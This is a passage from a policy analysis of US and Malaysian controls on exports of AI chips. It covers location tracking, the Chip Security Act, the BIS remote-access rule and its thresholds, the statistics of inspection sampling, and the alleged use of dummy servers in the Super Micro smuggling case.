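The program had little value against smuggling while it was optional. Operators could decline to take part, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia began to change this in November 2026. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must now enroll to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg.

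Nvidia announced a much broader requirement on November 30, the day before Congress began questioning its executives about how its chips had reached China. All neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the records will support BIS audits and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person.

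Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date, didn't say which generations of chips the requirement covers, and named no consequence for companies that refuse. Nvidia could threaten to stop selling to them. That threat would be strong while its chips are scarce, but weaker against a company that already has the chips it wants.

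Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that the company didn't say how many chips should be covered, so nobody outside can calculate the percentage. It is probably small, because chip companies make millions of AI chips a year. The program covers about 2 percent of Nvidia's data center chips if five million are in use, and about 1 percent if ten million are. Fleet Intelligence may cover about as many chips worldwide as smugglers moved into China in 2024. AI Frontiers cites an estimate of about 100,000 for that year by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, although the plausible range runs from tens of thousands to a million.

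The two groups probably overlap very little. Most of the 100,000 chips belong to companies that chose to install the program, and smugglers had a strong reason not to, so a clean record for those chips is weak evidence about the others. The new requirement will bring in companies that would rather have stayed out, but it covers only neoclouds, not universities or trading firms that buy servers supposedly for their own use.

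Nvidia may not know where a chip is even when it is enrolled. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. If a customer keeps the data until an audit, a chip could be missing for months before anyone outside the customer's company noticed. The location data also wouldn't reveal remote rental, since the chip stays in its rack.

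### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks into a legal duty for exporters, but it wouldn't necessarily require the delay method. The June 2026 text from the U.S. House lists several acceptable ways to detect diversion:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic confirmation by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still controls all the chips
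- signed answers to a trusted landmark, which the bill calls ping-based location verification

Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It might require landmark checks in Malaysia but accept an annual inventory from an American cloud company in Germany. This flexibility helps data centers with no outside connection, where landmark checks are impossible. It also means that the act could pass and take full effect without requiring landmark checks for any chip.

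Controls on paper would take a year or more to reach exporters. The House text sets these deadlines, counted from the day the act becomes law:

| Deadline | What Commerce has to do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| 2 years | Report on whether stronger mechanisms are necessary |

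If the Chip Security Act became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027. Rehman (2026), who supports stricter rules but has no legal training, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original bill allowed only 180 days. Rehman also objects that the audits are "periodic," since a holder who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

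The later text is also weaker on chips that stop responding. In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, as quoted by Rehman, the final rule would include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be. In the June text, the rule "may include" one. Without that duty, the rule would not require an exporter to tell anyone after learning that hundreds of chips had stopped responding. Both versions allow a reasonable time for repairs before any report is due.

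The act would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so chips already installed abroad when the rule takes effect would seem to fall outside it until they move. The act also doesn't direct Commerce to require any location mechanism that needs hardware changes. Most supporters welcome this, because a firmware update is faster and cheaper. But if Scher and Thiergart are right about the H100's firmware, an update may not be able to secure some of the chips that most need checking. Commerce could waive the requirements under certain conditions, including that they unduly burden American competitiveness, if it gave Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

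The bill has had broad support in Congress. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to the bill's legislative record. In July, *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that senators would add it to their version of the annual defense bill. It was still in that version in November, when The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed it. Eastland says the version that congressional leaders cleared in December requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so Commerce would apparently keep its choice of methods. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for the last half century.

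### The dispute over backdoors

China's top cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location checks could work as backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a system, that would give the United States access to Chinese computers. Nvidia denies this, but has itself cited the danger of backdoors to argue against controls built into chips. In August 2025 it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and Nvidia argued that hackers could find and use one.

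Transformer adds a commercial reason. Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same problem, because either could make foreign customers distrust its chips. If those customers turned to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, the United States would lose sales and could no longer track the computing power it wanted to monitor. Supporters answer that verification could make larger exports possible, because officials who can check where chips are have less reason to refuse a sale to a country with a smuggling problem.

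Supporters of the act reply that answering a landmark requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, since the chip's signed answer contains no customer data and the landmark cannot turn the chip off. CAIS Action Fund also rejects the comparison with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device designed with a built-in way for the US government to read private messages, because a location check needs only the chip's identity and the time.

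This is a good answer to the charge that the method needs a backdoor by design, but it addresses the worry about hackers less fully, because any new software that responds to outside messages can contain mistakes. The risk seems modest if the software only signs numbers, and larger if it shares a connection with tools that manage the chip. Publishing the code, as Nvidia has done with its Fleet Intelligence program, lets customers look for mistakes themselves.

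The House text of the act doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or geofencing that would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. But it doesn't forbid Commerce to impose either under other powers, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. CAIS Action Fund therefore goes too far when it claims that the act prohibits kill switches. The text would only partly reassure a foreign customer who worries about what a future administration might do.

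Fleet Intelligence raises a more practical privacy problem than the landmark method. Jacobs reports that it sends data on location, power use, chip utilization and memory traffic to Nvidia's cloud. CAIS Action Fund itself observes that power patterns could reveal a company's training schedule. Like the landmark method, the program cannot disable a chip, but it gives an American company a far more detailed view of its customers' work than an export check requires. A customer in Malaysia or the Gulf could reasonably ask for a version that reports only the chip's identity and approximate location.

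## Registering clusters and their customers

A registry of clusters could record who uses each cluster's computing power. Officials need this information to recognize remote rental, which neither a chip registry nor a location check can reveal.

An entry would list the cluster's address, operator and total TPP, any other sites that share its work, and every large customer and how much computing power each can use. The customer list is harder to keep current than a list of chips, because a server usually stays in place for years, while a customer can rent 500 chips on Monday and return them on Friday. To confirm a customer, an inspector would have to compare the entry with contracts, payments and login records, because looking at a rack doesn't reveal who is using it.

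Several companies may also share responsibility for one cluster. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that different parties may own the data center, guard it, own the servers, protect the network and use the computing power. A registry that recorded only the building's owner could miss the most important company.

To learn about these parties, the US government used to offer data centers approval in advance, and since November 2026 it has required chip suppliers to ask about their customers' customers.

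### Approval in advance

The Validated End-User program lets a foreign company apply once and then receive certain controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. BIS extended it to data centers in October 2024. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* says the program aims to make exports quick and reliable for trusted users the agency has already approved. Data centers therefore had a commercial reason to give BIS information about themselves.

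In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule divided the data center program into two parts. American companies and some from allied countries could apply for a universal authorization to build data centers almost anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one other country. A company with 200,000 chips, for example, had to keep at least 150,000 in the United States and those allied countries, and could install up to 14,000 in Malaysia. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also required companies to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. BIS would have known about such a move in advance, whereas most proposed chip registries record a transfer only when it takes place.

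The other version, the national authorization, covered named locations up to a fixed amount of TPP. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice for companies that file export declarations, explains that BIS would list the approved data centers in its public regulations so that exporters could recognize them. A company could list its corporate address instead of the data center's, so the list would not always have shown where the chips were.

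Both versions required reports to BIS and had security conditions that excluded people working for companies on US sanctions lists, government employees from China and other embargoed countries, and anyone who presented a high risk of diversion to those countries.

BIS would have learned a lot from the program about large, cooperative operators, but much less about smugglers. A company that secretly served Chinese customers could have avoided applying by buying its chips in a country where it needed no license. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made that harder by requiring licenses worldwide, but BIS never enforced it. In November 2026, BIS abolished the data center program along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. The general program for other goods remains, according to National Law Review (2026).

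### The 12-million-TPP threshold

The replacement, an interim final rule called Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors, took effect on November 19, 2026. Its stated purpose, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to keep companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on US chips. The rule makes information about a data center's customers a condition for supplying the data center, but it doesn't create a registry.

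A supplier needs a license if it knows that controlled chips or servers are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country or have an ultimate parent based there. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can need a license even without proof. BIS reviews applications case by case.

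The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. The rule would not stop a Chinese company from renting 2,000 H100s in Virginia, even though it would require a license to supply the same chips for the company's use in Japan.

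The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the number of chips needed to reach the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

A customer with access to 757 H100s has 11,984,824 TPP, just below the limit. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656. National Law Review's estimates for other hardware show how quickly newer chips reach the threshold:

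| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy each year without a license. A cluster below it could still do substantial work. At 40 percent of their peak speed for 16-bit calculations, 757 H100s would take nearly 13 months to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is slow for a company competing at the frontier, but they could train smaller models in weeks.

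TPP measures speed, not the length of the rental. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though the second gets about 36 times as much computing.

Law firms also differ on whether the threshold applies to each restricted company separately or to all the restricted companies a data center serves. Suppose a data center rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, giving each access to 7.9 million TPP, or 15.8 million combined. WilmerHale describes a combined total, which would put this data center over the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as applying to a single company, and advises operators to track each customer group. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could settle the question in the final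 rule.

### Linked sites and later changes of use

An operator can't stay below the 12 million TPP threshold by dividing one large cluster among several of its buildings. The threshold applies to a single data center or to linked data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so two sites with 400 H100s each count as one cluster of 800 if they work as one service for a Chinese customer.

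The rule also covers chips that a data center already has. If the operator starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company two years after installing them, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs authorization, even though the chips haven't moved. According to WilmerHale, this applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and American-owned data centers abroad get no exception. A supplier that ships without a license must tell the recipient about the requirement.

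BIS also still applies the older test of whether a restricted company uses more than half of a data center's computing power. The two tests catch different arrangements:

| H100s in the data center | Rented to one Chinese company | More than half? | Above 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 500 | No | No |

The first two cases require a license, but the third does not, assuming the data center has no other restricted customers. An operator therefore has to know how much each customer uses and what share of the site that represents.

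WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule. The agency had supported the remote access bill, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, and then issued the rule without waiting for Congress. A successful court challenge could leave the controls on chip shipments in place but weaken the duty to monitor who uses the chips afterward.

### Customer checks

Suppliers now have to ask about both their customers and their customers' customers. A server maker that sells to a cloud company in Japan must find out how the cloud company checks its own customers, and keep enough information to show BIS. The checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone based in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS, quoted in National Law Review, says the aim is to prevent companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs."

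Cloud companies also have to look beyond who owns the customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule covers customers from unrestricted countries if they train AI models for a restricted company or provide models to one. If a Japanese software firm rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shenzhen, the cloud company has to ask what the firm is doing with the chips, even though its owners are Japanese. Katten recommends putting the answers into the contract, along with a ban on resale and a right to audit the customer.

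If the cloud company can't or won't provide enough information, that is a red flag. BIS will then presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping. This presumption gives the cloud company a strong reason to cooperate, since it could lose access to new chips. But it doesn't help much against a customer who provides complete but false paperwork. The supplier also earns money from the sale, so it has little reason to question a plausible answer.

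Honest cloud companies may also hesitate to give a supplier their customer lists, which are commercially valuable, particularly if the supplier or one of its partners also rents out computing power. A cloud company could send the names directly to BIS and give the supplier only a confirmation, but under the rule, the supplier is expected to have the information about the checks itself.

Most of the information therefore stays in the files of many separate companies. BIS receives some of it automatically, but only in certain cases:

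| Situation | What BIS receives |
|---|---|
| Supplier or operator needs a license | An application |
| US-headquartered recipient in one of five listed countries | A monthly report on the shipments |
| Customer uses the exemption for recommender systems | A filing with the customer's name, the TPP and the checks performed |
| Ordinary sale elsewhere, with restricted customers below the threshold | Nothing, unless BIS asks for the records |

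BIS can also inform a company that a specific shipment needs a license because it poses an unacceptable risk. This lets BIS act on a tip without first proving what the supplier knew, but it still depends on someone providing the tip.

### The transition and the recommender exemption

Data centers that already provided large amounts of computing power to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. According to Morrison Foerster, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." The applications could give BIS its first systematic list of large rental arrangements abroad, though it would include only those whose operators apply.

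Some operators have a good reason not to apply. If a Chinese company uses 60 percent of a data center, an application would reveal an arrangement that BIS says was already subject to a license requirement. BIS tells companies in violation to disclose this voluntarily, but disclosure doesn't guarantee immunity, and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first. National Law Review says the agency's interpretation may surprise many companies, which had believed such rentals were legal. A promise of leniency for arrangements disclosed before the deadline might have produced a more complete list.

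The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for online stores and social media. Systems that generate new text, images or software don't qualify. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* adds that a recommender is ineligible if it contains an AI model that can generate content.

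The exemption requires a filing that resembles a cluster registry entry because it links a named customer with an amount of TPP. The "only" condition is hard to verify because the same H100s can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the operator may not be able to tell if the customer encrypts its work. Katten also found an apparent contradiction in the rule. The preamble gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a license, but the exemption suggests they need none. Until BIS resolves this, a cautious operator may apply for a license anyway.

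### Five countries and the Emirates

The rule separately requires a license for controlled chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high and can add other countries. It reviews applications case by case, taking into account how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS.

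American companies are exempt, as are their foreign subsidiaries, provided that the supplier reports each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. National Law Review lists what a report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product name and number, control category, TPP and quantity
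- the date of the transaction

The reports could be the start of a register for these five countries. If an American cloud company receives 5,000 B200s in Malaysia, BIS will know that 180 million TPP has arrived and who owns the recipient. But the reports don't have to include serial numbers, so BIS couldn't use them to tell whether a B200 that later turned up in Shenzhen came from that shipment. They also don't include how much computing power each cloud customer rents.

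Holland & Knight reports a further license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. Katten, WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster list only the other five countries. The accounts may be compatible, because BIS extended its license requirement to the Emirates, among other countries, in October 2023, and Morrison Foerster says the new rule restores those earlier requirements. If so, the license requirement is not new, but the exception could be. The exception would keep part of the idea behind the Validated End-User program for one country. Only Holland & Knight describes it, so a company should check the regulation before assuming that it qualifies.

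### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export American high-performance AI chips or ship them through the country. The requirement gives Malaysian officials a legal basis for stopping chips on their way to China, which US officials don't have there. It doesn't affect a Chinese company that rents chips that stay in Malaysia.

The Vanguard USA reported on planned disclosures of chip imports and power use, which would cover only controlled chips. The government expects to introduce a bill in 2027. Until it passes, data centers have no comparable legal duty to give the ministry these figures when asked.

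The disclosures and export permits together would let Malaysia count missing chips nationwide. If companies import 100,000 controlled chips and receive permits to export 20,000, but data centers can account for only 76,000, officials need to ask about the other 4,000. Power use is another rough check, because a site that claims to run 10,000 chips should use far more electricity than one that runs 1,000.

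The ministry could not learn from any of this who rents the chips. A data center operator in Johor could truthfully declare 10,000 H100s and their power use while a Chinese company used all of them. The ministry could identify that company only if the bill also required the names of large customers, their ultimate parents and the amount of computing power each customer can use. Malaysia may have some reason to go further than it has announced, since BIS considers a country's enforcement when it decides on licenses. The Commerce Department has also said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

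### Hidden owners, resellers and landlords

A Chinese company that wants to evade the US rule can rent chips through a firm that looks independent. It might set up a firm in Singapore, have a local director hold the shares on its behalf, and use the firm to rent 2,000 H100s. The ownership check would reveal the connection if a public company register recorded it, but not if it existed only in a private agreement. A careful cloud company would also look at who pays the bills, where the users log in, and whether a new firm with three employees has a plausible use for 2,000 chips. These clues can also mislead, since a Chinese engineer who logs in from Shanghai may work for a German carmaker.

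Resellers make customers harder to identify, even when no one lies. A data center may rent 3,000 chips to a broker, which divides them among 40 customers and treats their names as confidential. The US rule covers this indirect access, and a data center that can't get the names may be unable to give its supplier enough information, which is a red flag. The supplier can then insist on the names or refuse to ship. If the chips are already installed, its main leverage is over the next order. A cluster registry would work better if brokers also had to file entries, because how much they rented out could then be compared with how much they rented from data centers.

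Landlords have even less information. In a co-location data center, tenants bring their own servers and rent only space, power and cooling. The landlord can measure how much electricity a tenant uses but normally can't see who logs in to the tenant's machines. The US rule partly solves this by making whoever possesses the servers responsible for their use, so a supplier should question the tenant. Malaysia's bill will need a similar distinction between landlords and tenants. If only landlords have to report, they may declare the building's power use accurately but know nothing about the chips their tenants imported.

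### Orders split below the threshold

A Chinese company could also obey the limit at every data center and still rent far more than 12 million TPP. Suppose that it rents 500 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, each of which has 5,000 chips:

| | Chips rented | TPP | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in Japan | 500 | 7,916,000 | 10% |
| Operator in Germany | 500 | 7,916,000 | 10% |
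| Operator in Canada | 500 | 7,916,000 | 10% |
| Total | 1,500 | 23,748,000 | |

If none of the operators has other restricted customers, none exceeds either limit. The sites might count as linked if the customer used them together for one job, but an operator would have to know about the other two contracts to notice. Its supplier wouldn't know about them either. Malaysia's plan wouldn't reveal the common customer, because the three operators' declarations, even if truthful, would cover only chips and power.

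A central registry could add up the three rentals, but only if operators also reported customers well below the licensing threshold. With a reporting threshold of 1 million TPP, or 64 H100s, the Chinese company would have to spread its 1,500 chips over at least 24 operators to avoid being reported. That would be expensive to arrange and would make it hard to train one large model. The lower threshold would also cover many universities and small companies with no connection to China, so a short notification would make more sense for them than a license application.

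Whoever runs the registry would still need to recognize that the three customers were the same company. If each contract named a different front company, the totals would stay separate until someone connected them through a shared owner, bank account or group of engineers.

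## Inspecting declared sites

If a data center has declared 10,000 H100s, someone has to go there to find out whether all 10,000 are in the building. A location check can only place a chip within 80 or 300 kilometers of a landmark, and a contract can only show which customer rents it.

The inspector has to establish that the chips on site are the registered ones, not fakes or chips borrowed from another site, and that none are missing. The chips also have to stay where they are after the inspector leaves.

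### How many chips to check

Checking all 10,000 chips would show whether any are missing, but at ten minutes per chip it would take one inspector almost 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. Checking a random sample is much faster and still detects large losses.

Suppose that a site has declared N chips, that d of them are missing, and that the inspector picks n registry entries at random and asks to see those chips. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − n/N. The loss goes unnoticed only if all d missing chips escape. The detection probability P is therefore about

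P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>,

and solving for n gives the sample size:

n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/d</sup>).

The formula treats the missing chips as if each escaped independently of the others. The exact sample is slightly smaller, so an inspector who uses the formula errs on the safe side. For 10,000 declared chips and a detection probability of 95 percent, it gives these results:

| Chips missing | Chips to check |
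|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 10 | 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The number of chips an inspector has to check depends much more on the share that are missing than on the size of the site. If 1 percent are missing, the inspector has to check about 259 chips at a site with 1,000, and only about 300 at a site with a million.

A clean sample doesn't prove that nothing is missing. An inspector who finds all 295 sampled chips can be fairly confident that fewer than 100 are missing from the site. But if ten were missing, the inspector would have only a 26 percent chance of noticing.

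Honest operators will also fail this test fairly often. If 20 of the 10,000 entries are out of date because technicians forgot to report repairs, a sample of 295 will include at least one of them about 45 percent of the time. An inspector should therefore treat a single discrepancy as a reason to ask for the repair records and check more chips.

The way the inspector draws the sample also matters, because H100s usually come in servers of eight. Suppose smugglers have taken 12 whole servers, or 96 chips. If the inspector opens 37 servers and checks all eight chips in each, for a total of 296, the chance of detecting the loss is only about 30 percent. Checking one chip in each of 295 servers raises the chance to about 96 percent, but requires opening many more machines.

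### Reading labels instead of chips

The formula assumes that the inspector always notices when a chip in the sample is missing. That may not be true if the holder has put a dummy in its place. If the inspector recognizes a dummy with probability q, the detection probability falls to

P ≈ 1 − (1 − q × n/N)<sup>d</sup>.

With 10,000 declared chips, 100 dummies and a sample of 295, the results are:

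| Chance of recognizing a dummy | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 0% | 0% |

An inspector who only reads labels is close to the bottom row, because a smuggler can put a genuine label on a dummy. In that row a larger sample doesn't help, and even reading all 10,000 labels would reveal nothing wrong. The 10 percent row is probably too optimistic as well, because if one workshop made all the dummies, an inspector who accepts the first will probably accept the rest.

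A better check is to open the server, or to switch it on and have each chip prove its identity with its secret key, using equipment the inspector brought. This is difficult in a warehouse, where the servers are boxed and lack a suitable power supply. But the inspector can pick a few boxes at random and insist that the holder unpack and run them. If half the servers are dummies, testing five will expose at least one about 97 percent of the time.

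### The Super Micro case

US prosecutors allege that smugglers passed off dummy servers as real ones in both a company audit and a government inspection. On March 19, 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, senior vice president and board member of the server maker Supermicro. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer." Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), released the same day, confirmed the company's connection to all three and noted that the company is not a defendant.

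The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers, supposedly for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without a license. The indictment calls the buyer only "Company-1," but Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies it as OBON, a company in Bangkok.

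By fiscal 2024, the buyer was Super Micro's 11th-largest customer (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*). As its orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly helped produce false leases so that the buyer would appear to have enough data center space, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee, to carry out the first audit in late 2024.

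Super Micro planned a stricter audit for August 2025. Sun and Chang allegedly prepared for it by filling the buyer's warehouses with non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. The Department of Justice says there were thousands of replicas, while Gerut writes of hundreds. Sun expected to need about 100 people, forklift operators and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. During the audit, Super Micro's compliance worker was allegedly elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for. Sun then told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses.

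In December 2025, BIS sent an officer to carry out its own end-use check. Sun and another broker allegedly reused some of the August dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Sun then allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

These allegations cast more doubt on the company's audits than on the BIS check. Prosecutors say the audits let the orders continue for about a year. The Department of Justice calls the December staging an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say whether it fooled the officer. Prosecutors filed the indictment about three months later.

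### Two dollar figures and three defendants

News reports put the size of the scheme at either $2.5 billion or $510 million. The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers that the Southeast Asian company bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The $510 million is the part of that total for servers assembled in the United States and allegedly diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

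The $510 million is therefore about a fifth of the total purchases, and prosecutors call it a minimum for those few weeks. The other $2 billion worth of servers did not necessarily stay in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the scheme sent massive quantities to China, but their public summary gives no total for what arrived there.

The start date of new export restrictions may explain why so many servers moved in those weeks. The US government announced the restrictions in January 2025, and they were due to start in mid-May. Gerut quotes a message that Liaw allegedly sent the buyer in January: "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

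Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* lists one count of obstructing justice and three of conspiracy, to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea makes the account of the staged warehouses much more credible, because he allegedly did much of the staging himself, but it doesn't prove what Liaw knew.

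*Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer revealed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro.

Super Micro's independent directors found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme, but published few details. The company dismissed several employees for breaking company policy. Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. The country's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

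### Making sure the chips stay

Even a perfect inspection shows only where the chips were that day. A holder who knows the date can borrow genuine servers for the visit, or show the same servers at one site on Monday and at another on Thursday. Inspectors can prevent the second trick by visiting both sites on the same day or by putting numbered seals on the servers they have checked.

Surprise visits make both tricks harder. Suppose a site has a one-in-twelve chance of a visit each month. If smugglers empty it the day after an inspection, they have about a 59 percent chance of going six months without another. If the monthly chance is one in four, that falls to about 18 percent. But an officer who needs permission from a foreign government or a landlord may find it hard to visit unannounced.

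Video inspections cost less than visits, so inspectors can do them more often. An employee at the site carries a camera, and the inspector says which rack to open and which serial number to show. Avellar warns that holders can stage or manipulate a video inspection more easily than a visit, for instance with an AI-generated feed. Unexpected instructions make a prepared recording useless, but a system that generates video live may still be able to follow them. Avellar therefore sees video as a supplement to visits, and would reserve visits mainly for high-risk exports because they take so much work.

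Between visits, monitoring software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence may show that a chip has stopped reporting. It can't monitor servers still in their boxes, such as those the buyer in the Super Micro case supposedly kept in its warehouses. Expensive servers left in boxes for months are suspicious, since they earn their owner nothing. There can be an innocent explanation, such as a delay in building the data center, so an inspector should ask when the servers will be installed and return on that date.

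### How much BIS can inspect

BIS has very few people to send on inspections. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* reported in 2025 that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia, and that end-use inspections have historically covered less than 1 percent of controlled goods overall. The share for AI chips could be higher or lower. The article argues for automatic location checks, and its author works in risk and compliance at a private company, but the staff shortage is not in serious dispute.

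One officer could not apply the sampling rule to many sites. At ten minutes per chip, checking a sample of 295 takes about 49 hours, more than a working week, excluding travel. A sample of 2,590, enough to detect ten missing chips, would take almost 11 working weeks.

Random checks at this rate pose little risk to smugglers. If BIS checked 1 percent of shipments at random, a smuggler could send 68 before the chance of even one check reached 50 percent. BIS can raise that chance by concentrating on suspicious buyers, and some of its checks do produce results. ALX Solutions, a California company whose owners allegedly sent chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia, failed an end-use check in Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster. Prosecutors charged two people in that case in August 2025.

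Morrison Foerster reports that Congress raised BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026 by 23 percent and set aside several million dollars for enforcing the semiconductor controls. But if BIS spread the increase evenly over its staff, the extra money wouldn't pay for even a second officer in Southeast Asia. To add one, the agency would have to put much more of the money there. The officers would also need training in how to test a server, since an extra officer who only read labels would add very little.

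### Inspectors who work for the seller

Most of the people who visit buyers work for the sellers. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they use the machines and to accept in-person inspections. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell.

A case in Taiwan shows how inspections can go wrong. Super Micro's Taiwan office requires an in-person audit for any order of eight or more servers, with checks by its own staff and Nvidia's, according to The Next Web (2026). On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people for illegally selling servers to buyers in China. They include a distribution manager at Nvidia, two sales managers at Super Micro, the chief executive of a distributor, and a project manager at a company that rents out data center space, according to Focus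 Taiwan (2026).

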